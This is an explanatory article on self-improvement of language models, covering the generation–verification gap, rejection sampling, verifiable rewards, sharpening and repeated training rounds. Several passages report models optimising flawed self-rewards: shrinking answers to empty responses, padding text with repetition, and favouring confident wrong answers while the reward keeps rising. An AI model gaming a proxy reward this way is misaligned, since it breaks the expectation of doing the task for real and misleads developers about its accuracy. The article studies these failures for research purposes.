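# The generation–verification gap and the self-improvement of language models

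## How a model can learn from its own outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Self-improvement is further training on examples from the model itself. The model produces many answers, something picks out the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely.

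*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for interest in self-improvement. Expert-written examples are costly and scarce, and once a model does as well as the experts in some field, it can learn little from their corrections. When a model learns from its own answers, a generator produces them and a verifier scores or accepts them, and the result depends heavily on the verifier. The generation–verification gap is the rise in average quality that comes from keeping the answers the verifier prefers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defined this quantity and concluded that it largely determines how far a model can improve itself.

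### One round on one problem

For each next word or word fragment, a language model computes a probability for every possible continuation. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A second run on the same question makes different draws, so the reasoning may differ and so may the answer. (Always taking the likeliest continuation, known as greedy decoding, gives the same answer every time and leaves nothing to choose between.)

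Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate this with a school problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? She has nine eggs to sell, so the answer is $18. Of the three sampled solutions in their illustration, two reach $18 by different routes and one goes wrong on the way. A round of self-improvement on this problem has four steps (the numbers here are invented):

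1. Sample. The model writes ten solutions. Six end in $18 and four in something else.
2. Verify. A verifier looks at each solution. It is decent but imperfect, and accepts five of the six correct solutions and one of the four wrong ones.
3. Select. The six accepted solutions stay and the rest go. Five of the six are correct, so the share of correct solutions has risen from 60% to 83%. Those 23 percentage points are the generation–verification gap on this problem.
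4. Train. Developers train the model on the six that remain. If the training reproduced the selected set perfectly, a single attempt would now succeed 83% of the time.

A real round covers thousands of problems, and the updated model can then start another.

The training in step four is usually fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a small, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each example's answer becomes more probable after its question. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the training objective normally doesn't include the question, so the model learns how to respond rather than how to ask.

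Rejection sampling means drawing many outputs from a model, discarding those the verifier rejects and fine-tuning on the rest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its area, and small choices in it matter. In Lambert's worked example there are five questions with four scored answers each. Taking the best answer to each question gives five training examples, one per question. Taking the five highest-scoring answers overall also gives five, but one question appears twice and another not at all. Lambert also proposes a control in which a second copy of the model is fine-tuned on answers picked at random from the same pool. If the copy trained on selected answers does no better than this one, the selection was not giving useful signal, even if the test score rose.

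Reinforcement learning replaces the accept-or-discard decision with a number, the reward. Each output receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more probable and the others less so. The updated model then produces new outputs. Most recipes also penalize drifting too far from the starting model. When the reward depends on an automatic check, such as a match with a known answer or successful execution of code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) credit RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning and name DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series among the models that relied on it.

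This literature often uses two measures, pass@1, which is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each attempt at Janet's problem succeeds independently with probability 0.6, pass@1 is 0.6 and pass@4 is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97. The difference between the two is the most that selecting among the samples can improve accuracy. A perfect verifier choosing from four samples would find a correct one about 97% of the time. If the model never produces a correct answer to a problem, pass@k is zero for every k and no verifier can help.

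The practice of repeatedly training a model on its own outputs is older than language models. He et al. trace part of it to pseudo-labelling, in which an image classifier labels unlabelled pictures and uses its confident guesses in its next round of training. Game-playing programs used a version called expert iteration. The program searches through future positions to find better moves than its first guess, then trains to imitate the result, so the next search starts from a stronger player.

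### Where the verdict comes from

Nothing in the four steps settles who or what does the verifying, and the sources differ a great deal in what they bring.

The verdict may be an outside signal, which is information about correctness that does not come from the model, such as an answer key, a test run, a proof checker's result or a human label. STaR, an early version of the loop for language models, used known answers. He and colleagues stress that the quality of such verdicts need not decline as training goes on, since a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model's programs become more sophisticated. This is true of the compiler, but tests can still miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

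A trained judge is a separate model that has learned to score outputs. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the judge learned from sampled solutions labeled by whether they reached the correct final answer. At test time, the system sampled many solutions and returned the one with the highest score. For tasks without a correct answer, the usual judge is a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the one they prefer. Training treats the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the judge's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A trained judge therefore adds outside information, but only what its labels contained, and it has to extrapolate when the generator produces outputs unlike those it learned from.

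Finally, developers can use the model itself to check its solutions. They can prompt it to grade a solution from 1 to 10, or read the probability it assigns to the word "Correct". They can use its confidence in its own text as a self-reward, a training score computed without any outside signal. Or they can take a majority vote, which treats the model's most frequent answer over many samples as the correct one. On Janet's problem, the vote gives $18, and a filter that keeps only solutions with that answer keeps all six good ones. When the most frequent answer is wrong, the same filter keeps the solutions with that answer and discards any correct ones.

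Researchers differ on which of these to call "self-improvement". Yang and colleagues apply the term to any loop that runs without continuous human involvement, even if it includes teacher models and external verifiers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for improvement without external feedback. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line and uses "cross-improvement" when external data enters the verification step. The narrower usage is more informative, because a model that trains against an answer key is learning from the key through its own attempts, and its progress is not evidence that it could have improved alone. The term "unsupervised" is also ambiguous. He and colleagues use it for both majority votes and proof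 checkers, since neither needs a human label.

### The puzzle about information

If the model supplies both the answers and the verdicts, it is not obvious how it could learn anything. Huang and colleagues put the difficulty in terms of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let W stand for the facts one cares about, such as the correct answers to a set of problems, M for the model, and S for everything the model writes, its verdicts included. S depends on W only by way of M, and the theorem then gives

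I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The samples cannot reveal more about the correct answers than the model already contained, and neither can a new model built from the old one and its samples. An answer key escapes the inequality because its verdicts depend on W directly.

Huang and colleagues argue that a model can contain knowledge it does not reliably use. On this view, self-improvement makes that knowledge accessible with less computation, without adding any. For example, Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Greedy decoding solved 56.5% of them, while a majority vote over 40 samples from the same model solved 74.4%, with no training and no outside signal. The additional correct answers were in some sense already in the model, but finding them took 40 attempts per problem.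 Training the model on the majority answers is a way to get them in one attempt.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, dispute the puzzle's premise. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, starting from rules and a training procedure that were both simple to describe, and reached superhuman strength. By the standard measures, it acquired almost no information. Finzi and colleagues think this shows a fault in the measures, which are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone. A learner with limited computing power does gain information when a computation spells out what the rules imply. Their alternative measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that such a learner can extract from data. This answers the claim that self-training must be futile, but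 it does not show that self-training will help on any particular task. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on other tasks.

The same puzzle arises when the judge is a trained reward model. A reward model can only lose information relative to the human preferences it learned from, so using one would seem to have no advantage over training the generator on those preferences directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised assumptions both methods produce the same model. In practice, training with a reward model tends to work better. Of the explanations they examined, the one with the least evidence against it was that on many tasks a good judge is simpler than a good generator, and so easier to learn from the same data.

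### Why checking might be easier than solving

That explanation relies on an intuition most people have from puzzles. Checking a completed sudoku only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, which takes a minute or two and no ingenuity. Solving one requires trying digits, following their consequences and often taking them back. Computer scientists have shown that, for grids of any size, the number of steps needed to check a solution grows modestly with the grid, while solving is NP-hard. No known method for solving stays fast as the grid grows, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Language models have a similar asymmetry. Huang and colleagues note that computing the probability a model gives to a particular response is easy, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case.

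*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that, unlike sudoku, are no easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a novel diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can make checking quick on a task where it would otherwise be slow.

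A model may be unable to check sudoku solutions even though they are easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues found many models that could not check them well enough to benefit. The gap depends on the generator, the verifier and the task together, so researchers have to measure it.

### A strong and a weak form of the thesis

The claim that verification limits self-improvement comes in two strengths, and much of the disagreement about it comes from sliding between them.

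In its strong form, the claim is that a model training on its own outputs gains only what its own verification supplies, so improvement stops once its verdicts no longer separate better outputs from worse ones. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made a general version of this claim in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), where he argued that a machine can build and maintain a body of knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". Sun and colleagues present the language-model version as a conjecture and build equations on it. Song and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that self-improvement is "largely governed" by the generation–verification gap, but they do argue that indefinite improvement is unrealistic without new information.

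In the weak form, better verification allows more gain. This leaves open where the verification comes from and whether anything else contributes. Sutton's more recent position, as described in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, is closer to this form. He holds that discovery needs evaluation, which may come from people, a formal proof or a successful program run. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes the related "verifier's law", a bold claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Its main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But as the essay observes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to verify.

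Experiments that vary a model's skill at verifying support the weak form more directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its own solutions also improved the solutions. On several benchmarks, they improved about as much as when the model was trained to solve problems, which did not make it better at checking. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when it revised them using its own feedback. Models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the results of training with true verdicts. Other groups have reported gains in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so size is at best a rough guide to whether a model will improve.

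The strong form is harder to test. A counterexample would be a model that got better at solving problems even though its own judgements in training were unreliable. Experiments with an answer key cannot provide one, because the judgements come from outside the model. Some gains without a key do not count either. Song and colleagues found that accuracy rose by more than the gap after one round, but they traced the excess to models learning to write answers in the format the test required. A small result of the right kind comes from He and colleagues. They trained a model on single problems for which its own reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, and it still began to solve two other problems that it had been getting wrong. Their explanation is that training made the model more confident in general, which helped where it already leaned towards the right answer. If so, the gain did come from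 the model's own judgement, but on problems that it never judged in training, and a gap measured on the training problems would not have predicted it.

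## Theory: where the gain in one round comes from

The arithmetic on Janet's problem carries over to any task and any verifier, and Song and colleagues give it a general form. Write f(y | x) for the probability that the generator answers prompt x with output y, and u(x, y) for the true quality of that output, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the average of u over prompts and outputs, which for right-or-wrong tasks is simply pass@1. A developer without an outside signal never sees u. What they have is the score from a verifier g, which they convert into a weight w that is zero or positive. Reweighting the outputs gives a new distribution:

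f[w](y | x) = f(y | x) · w(x, y) / E[w]

Here E[w] is the average weight of the generator's outputs for that prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In rejection sampling, w is 1 for outputs that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β on drifting from the starting model corresponds to a softer weight, w = exp(score/β). The generation–verification gap is then

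gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

So far nobody has trained anything. For training to turn the gap into a better model, Song and colleagues require three conditions. Outputs for the same prompt must vary in quality, which rules out greedy decoding. Verification must be informative enough to make the gap positive. And the updated model f′ must imitate f[w] closely. If its average quality differs from that of f[w] by at most ε_update, the update error, then

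J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε_update.

The proof is only a line of subtraction, but the result separates what judging contributed from what training lost. One way to bound the update error is to use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. When quality runs from 0 to 1, a trained model within 0.05 of f[w] in this distance loses at most five percentage points of quality.

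### The gap as a covariance

Song and colleagues note that the gap is positive whenever weight and quality are positively correlated among the generator's outputs. For a single prompt, a short calculation turns this into an exact formula. The average quality after reweighting is E[wu]/E[w], so

gap = E[wu]/E[w] − E[u] = (E[wu] − E[w]·E[u]) / E[w] = Cov(w, u) / E[w].

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs for some prompt are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 of all outputs. Of these, 0.32/0.50 = 64% are correct, a gap of 24 percentage points. The covariance between acceptance and correctness is 0.32 − 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12, and dividing it by the acceptance rate of 0.50 gives the same gap, 0.24. Reinforcement learning weights outputs more softly. With a reward of 1 for accepted outputs, 0 for rejected ones,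 and β = 1, the same verdicts would raise accuracy only to 51%. As β shrinks, accuracy approaches 64%.

More generally, let p be the starting accuracy, a the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The gap is p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b). It is zero if the outputs are all correct or all wrong, or if a = b, as when the verifier accepts 90% of both correct and wrong outputs.

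| Starting accuracy | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share kept | Accuracy of kept outputs | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 64% | 24 | 40% |
| 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% | 96% | 6 | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 33% | 12% | 7 | 8% |
| 40% | 20% | 1% | 9% | 93% | 53 | 88% |

The verifier in the last row is much stricter. It rejects four in five correct outputs but still produces by far the largest gap, because the quality of the kept outputs depends on the ratio of a to b. The stricter verifier requires more computation, since the generator must produce about twelve outputs for each one kept, instead of two.

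The relative gap in the last column divides the gap on each prompt by the generator's distance from a perfect score on that prompt, then averages over prompts. Song and colleagues introduced it because a generator that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one percentage point, however good the verifier. In the second row, the same verifier has a smaller gap on a stronger generator but a larger relative gap. In practice, a and b would change, because a stronger generator's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to spot.

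Averages over many prompts can also hide losses. Suppose a majority vote filters the samples for two problems. On the first, 40% of the samples are correct and the wrong answers are scattered, so the vote picks the right answer and the gap is +60 points. On the second, 30% are correct but a single wrong answer is more common, so the vote keeps only that answer and the gap is −30 points. The average gap is +15 points, yet a model that learned to reproduce the selected outputs exactly would never solve the second problem again. Song and colleagues point out that a developer with a few labelled examples could detect a negative correlation and correct it by reversing the weights, though those labels are an outside signal.

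### Sharpening

The formula doesn't explain why weight and quality should be correlated when one model supplies both the outputs and the verdicts. Huang and colleagues offer an account for the simplest possible self-reward, the log-likelihood:

r_self(y | x) = log π(y | x),

where π is the starting model. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Sharpening, in this case, means training the model until it nearly always produces y\*(x), its own likeliest response to x.

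A model that picks words one at a time can easily miss that response. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, but only one follows B. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a response of probability 0.06, while the response beginning with B has probability 0.4. Sampling at a lower temperature favours the likelier word at each step, which makes B even less likely. Squaring the two word probabilities and rescaling them raises A from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead raises B from 40% to 82%. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove more generally that sharpening whole responses favours words with more predictable continuations, and that no rule based only on the next word can reproduce this.

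Huang and colleagues call hidden knowledge computational because the model already determines y\*(x), but finding it may take an enormous search.

Sharpening a model does not violate the data-processing inequality, which limits information, not accuracy. A sharpened model contains no more information than the original, and usually less, since it has dropped the alternatives. But its chance of answering correctly in one attempt can still rise from 40% to nearly 100%. Random sampling does not get around the limit on information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that internal randomness can change what a learner explores but adds no information about the source unless something ties it to that source.

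Computation can leave a learner with more to learn, but it does not always do so. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple deterministic rule. Under one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under another they made no progress, and under a third they kept improving as training continued. The rules are equally short to write down, so the difference came from what the computation produced.

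### How many samples sharpening takes

If a model gives its likeliest response a probability of one in a thousand, it will take about a thousand samples to see that response once. Huang and colleagues average this waiting time over prompts and call the result the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π(y\*(x) | x) ].

C_cov averages reciprocals, so the hardest prompts contribute the most to it. If the probability is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, C_cov is 505.

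They then consider any method that can only draw responses from the model and read off their likelihoods. The aim is for the new model to give y\*(x) a probability above one half on all but a fraction ε of prompts. (One half is enough because greedy decoding then finds y\*(x) every time.) For the worst family Π of possible models with coverage coefficients up to about C, the total number of samples m must satisfy

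m ≳ C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))),

where |Π| is the number of models in the family and ≳ ignores constant factors. In words, the number of samples must grow almost in proportion to the coverage coefficient, and halving the permitted share of failures roughly quadruples it.

A simple method comes close to this limit by drawing a batch of responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the most likely response in each batch. The batch size has to grow in proportion to C_cov/ε and the number of prompts in proportion to 1/ε, so the total number of draws grows as C_cov/ε². If the batch size is instead adjusted to each prompt, the total grows only as 1/ε. This is below the lower bound because that bound assumes the same number of draws for every prompt.

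These numbers get large quickly for real text. If a solution has 200 words or word fragments, each with probability 0.95, the whole solution has a probability of about 1 in 28,500. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of coverage is stringent. They also prove versions of their results for responses that are only close to the most likely, and these versions have a much weaker coverage requirement.

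Exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. The algorithm repeatedly updates the model, with a bonus for new kinds of response, and samples from the updated versions instead of relying on the starting model to produce a good response. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then depends on how complicated the family of models is, not on C_cov. In one simple family with d adjustable parameters, this number grows as a power of d, while the fine-tuning recipe can need exponentially many samples. The proof assumes that for every prompt, the most likely response is more probable than the second most likely by some fixed factor.

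There is a catch, and it concerns running time. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners with an outside reward, and count requests for a reward separately from calls to the model. Good coverage turns out to be unnecessary for economising on rewards. But the number of calls to the model, and so the running time, must still grow with a closely related coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the size of the reward and the penalty β. Foster and colleagues also prove that, even for the simple family above and even with good coverage, no method of the kind that Huang and colleagues adapted can both economise on rewards and be guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time. Such methods explore only through the succession of models they train. A method that spends extra computation on drawing responses from the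 starting model can do both when coverage is good. Exploration therefore saves verdicts more surely than it saves computation. That is valuable when a verdict means a human label or a slow proof check. It is worth less in self-improvement, where the model can score its own response cheaply. (These limits on running time are for outside rewards, so they may not carry over exactly.)

### Trying it on real models

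Huang and colleagues first tested sharpening without any training. They drew 50 responses to each question from seven models, kept the one with the highest log-likelihood, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding. The main tasks were GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, logic questions, and college-level biology, physics and chemistry.

Choosing the likeliest of the 50 responses gave higher accuracy than taking a single ordinary sample for every model and task. The gains over greedy decoding were less consistent. Every model improved on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved, but this is a weak standard. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples rose, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to mean much or because the likeliest responses were short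 ones that skipped the reasoning. For most questions at least one of the 50 responses was correct, so a better self-reward could have selected correct responses more often.

They then fine-tuned on the selected responses for four pairings that had looked promising. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on its greedy accuracy by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on the logic questions and 1.8% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B improved by 8.9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6. These are relative increases, not percentage points, and they come from the best checkpoint of each training run. They show that training can capture some of the benefit of sampling 50 times, but they are a poor guide to the typical gain because the pairings were chosen for their promise.

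Tomihari and Sato obtained a similar result with a different procedure. They raised the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power, sampled approximately from the resulting distribution, and trained the model on these samples for 500 MATH problems. On 500 other MATH problems, ordinary samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct 51% of the time before training and 64% after. At a lower temperature, the untrained model reached 68% and the trained model 72%, so training added about four points to what lowering the temperature achieved alone.

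### The likeliest response and the correct one

The theorems on sharpening concern reaching the model's likeliest response. That this response is any good is an assumption, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Tomihari and Sato worked out what it requires. Let π_α be the distribution that results from raising the probability of every response to the power α and rescaling. At α = 1 this is the original model, and as α grows it concentrates on y\*(x). For each prompt, they prove,

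d/dα E[u] = Cov(u, log π),

with both the average and the covariance taken over responses from π_α. This is the covariance formula for one round again, now for a very small step. As a control, they sharpened a model with random weights, and its self-reward rose while its accuracy stayed at zero.

The covariance can change sign as α increases. For example, a prompt might have 45 correct solutions of probability 0.01 each, 500 wrong ones of probability 0.001 each, and a 5% chance of an empty response. Accuracy starts at 45%. It rises to 60% at α = 2, because each correct solution is likelier than each wrong one. It then falls to 7% at α = 4 and approaches zero as α grows further, because the empty response is likelier than any single solution.

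The response a model rates most likely can be empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search for the output that a translation model scored highest. For more than half the sentences, that output was empty. The usual approximate search had produced tolerable translations because it failed to find the highest-scoring output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on the language model LLaMA-7B and found that the likeliest response was empty for 70.7% of prompts. Further training on instructions and conversations lowered this figure to 16% and 7.7% in two versions of the model.

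Yoshida and colleagues show with a thought experiment that better modelling alone would not remove the problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Even for a model that has learned the distribution perfectly, a bad text becomes the likeliest output once that share exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. Good answers to an open question split their probability among many wordings, so a stock bad answer can be likelier than any one of them. This fits their finding that, in LLaMA-7B, most of the prompts with a non-empty likeliest response asked for a single fact.

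Fifty samples are unlikely to include such an output, but a training run can get much closer to it. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models directly towards their likeliest responses. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on the MATH test problems at its best checkpoint but ended at 19.6%. It ended at 60.0% in a run where ending a response early no longer improved the likelihood score, which suggests that short answers caused most of the drop. Training with an answer key was stable and reached 66.9%. In a larger model whose training they tracked in detail, the self-reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, so the problem was the reward rather than a failure to optimise it. A developer can stop training before accuracy collapses, but generally needs a test set with known answers to tell when.

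Another self-reward divides the log-likelihood by the length of the response. This removes the advantage of short answers, but He and colleagues found that training on this score led a model to pad its text with repetition. A majority vote avoids both problems by adding up the probabilities of all responses that reach the same answer. In the example with the empty response, the correct solutions would together count as 45% and win unless the wrong ones also agreed on an answer. Huang and colleagues found that choosing by majority or by length-adjusted likelihood generally improved accuracy more than choosing by plain likelihood. But voting is possible only where a program can compare the answers.

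## Theory: what happens when the rounds are repeated

The accuracy after one round of training is the starting point for the next, so the one-round formula can be applied repeatedly. Suppose, as an illustration, that the verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and that training reproduces the selected outputs perfectly. Each round then multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by 80/30. Accuracy on a single problem rises from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93%, and continues towards 100%. The gains shrink only because few errors remain, so a fixed and fairly poor verifier does not by itself make accuracy level off below 100%.

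This example unrealistically assumes that the verifier keeps catching 70% of wrong outputs, however many rounds the model has trained on the verifier's verdicts. Now suppose that 40% of outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of them. Another 40% contain errors that it usually detects, so it accepts only 10% of these. The remaining 20% contain errors that it cannot detect, so it accepts 80% of these too.

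| Rounds completed | Accuracy, no blind spot | Accuracy, blind spot | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Wrong outputs accepted (blind spot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 1 | 64% | 61.5% | 7.7% | 30.8% | 66% |
| 2 | 83% | 66.0% | 1.0% | 33.0% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 66.6% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 80% |

The two verifiers perform similarly on the starting model, where one accepts 30% of wrong outputs and the other, which has the blind spot, accepts 33%. But repeated selection with the second verifier removes the errors it can detect and leaves the hidden ones. By the end, it accepts wrong outputs as readily as correct ones, and the gap is practically zero, although its verdict on any particular output never changed. Accuracy cannot exceed 40/(40 + 20), or 66.7%, because selection never changes the ratio of correct outputs to hidden errors.

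The outcome is worse if the verifier accepts hidden errors slightly more often than correct answers. If it accepts 90% of the hidden errors, accuracy peaks at 61% after two rounds and falls to 38% by the tenth, below where it began, even though the share of outputs that the verifier accepts rises throughout. Models that train on their own majority votes can collapse in a similar way.

### Equations for the whole curve

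Laboratory runs do tend to level off, and Sun and colleagues tried to describe the entire curve. Their equations, which borrow the idea of potential energy from physics, track a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. Both enter as uncertainties, so lower is better. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to a single sampled response. For verifier uncertainty, U_v, the model samples 16 responses, grades them itself and discards those with low grades. From the rest, the procedure picks the likeliest response for its length, and U_v is the average negative log-probability of these picks. The difference G = U_s − U_v stands in for the generation–verification gap and drives the improvement:

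dU_s/dt = −αE,  dU_v/dt = −βE,  E ≈ kG − b.

Here t is training time in epochs (passes through the training problems), α and β set how quickly solver and verifier respond, and k and b come from approximating the driving force E by a straight line. If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k and both uncertainties level off. With a starting gap of G₀, the solver ends at

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) · (G₀ − b/k).

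As an invented example, suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 100 and the verifier's at 80, b/k is 2, and β is half of α. The solver's uncertainty falls by 36, to 64, and the verifier's falls by 18, to 62. The solver ends with much less uncertainty than the verifier started with, because training improved the verifier as well.

Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten epochs. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the uncertainties. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% for MATH and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K. They also compared versions of one small model from different stages of its development. The fitted α was 146 for a version with only basic fine-tuning and 16 for one that had already been through reinforcement learning, as expected if earlier training had used up most of the gap.

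The close fit is weak support for the theory, since many smooth curves that level off look exponential over ten epochs. The predicted levelling-off depends on the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier. If α and β were equal, the gap would never shrink and the solver would improve at a constant rate forever. If β were larger than α, the solver's improvement would accelerate. The gap did narrow in the experiments, but the equations do not explain why. The predicted limit is also very sensitive to the ratio of β to α. In the invented example, raising β from half of α to three quarters of α doubles the solver's gain, and raising it to nine tenths gives a negative uncertainty, which is impossible.

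They also do not require the gap to close. Sun and colleagues begin with a driving force that is zero only when the gap is zero, and the remaining gap of b/k appears when they replace that force with a linear function. The remaining gap may still be real, because imperfect training could leave part of a gap unused. Under the inequality of Song and colleagues, a round is no longer guaranteed to produce a gain once the gap is as small as the update error.

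A more serious weakness is the use of uncertainty to measure capability. Training directly minimises the uncertainty of the selected responses, so a fall in uncertainty shows only that the optimisation worked. Under the equations, it would be counted as progress even if the answers got worse. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.99, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was slightly positive. When this model and Phi-3-mini graded their MATH answers as either true or false, accuracy and uncertainty eventually fell together. Sun and colleagues suspect that the selection favoured confident wrong answers.

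Sun and colleagues also predict that a limited amount of outside data has about the same effect whenever it arrives. To test this, they replaced some of the self-selected responses with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They added these answers all in the first epoch, evenly over the run, or all in the eighth epoch. Phi-4-mini's final accuracy on MATH was 46.3%, 46.6% and 45.8% respectively, compared with 45.1% without the outside answers. These differences are small beside the total gain of about 16 points. Timing mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, the one case where the outside data helped much. Early answers added 4.3 points there, and late ones added only 2.2. On GSM8K, the same model did slightly worse with the outside answers than without them.

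### Levelling off with a perfect verifier

Gains can level off even when every verdict is correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a loop with an outside signal, in which the verifier has the correct answers. In each round, the model attempts n sampled questions once each and trains only on its correct attempts. If the model had some chance of answering every question correctly, a single round with unlimited data would raise its accuracy to 100%. Real rounds use finite data, and a model that gets few answers right has few examples to learn from.

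A model with accuracy x supplies about nx correct examples, and the error left after training on N examples shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Leaving out a small correction for chance, Liu and colleagues prove that accuracy after the next round is, with high probability, at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√(nx).

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and A is a constant that grows with the number of possible models that training has to choose among. Better models produce more usable examples, which improve the next model, but the benefit diminishes. For example, if γ is 0.05 and A/√n is 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy of a model that starts at 40% rises to 63%, 70% and 71%, and then stays there. If the model starts below about 5% or above 71%, the formula does not guarantee any improvement. Four times as many questions per round would widen the range in which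 improvement is guaranteed to between about 1% and 84%. A model outside the range might still improve.

When a model is 71% accurate, the gap between it and a perfect verifier is still 29 points. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the verifier can no longer help the model improve, because having too few examples can also cause one.

The experiments roughly follow this pattern. On easy exercises from the DeepMind Mathematics collection, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 19% to 35% in one round and then stayed at about 36% for two more. Qwen3-8B rose from 85% to 93% in three rounds, while Qwen3-32B started at 98% and fell to 97%. On GSM8K, three rounds with 600 questions each lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 23.5%. With 2,400 questions per round, its accuracy instead rose to 30.7%, and with up to 16 attempts at each of those questions, it rose to 32.9%. Qwen3-8B's starting score on GSM8K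 is about half that of the much older PaLM-540B, so the test conditions were probably restrictive, and the sizes of these gains may not carry over to ordinary use.

If a model fails nearly every hard problem, it can start on easier ones. Liu and colleagues compare training on one level of difficulty per round, from easy to hard, with training on an equal mixture in every round. Practice on easy problems raises the share of harder ones that the model gets right, so it has more correct attempts to learn from in the next round. Their guarantee is better for the easy-to-hard order when the steps in difficulty are moderate and each round has enough questions. The order hardly matters if the levels are nearly alike, and if they are far apart, a model that has learned one level still makes few correct attempts at the next.

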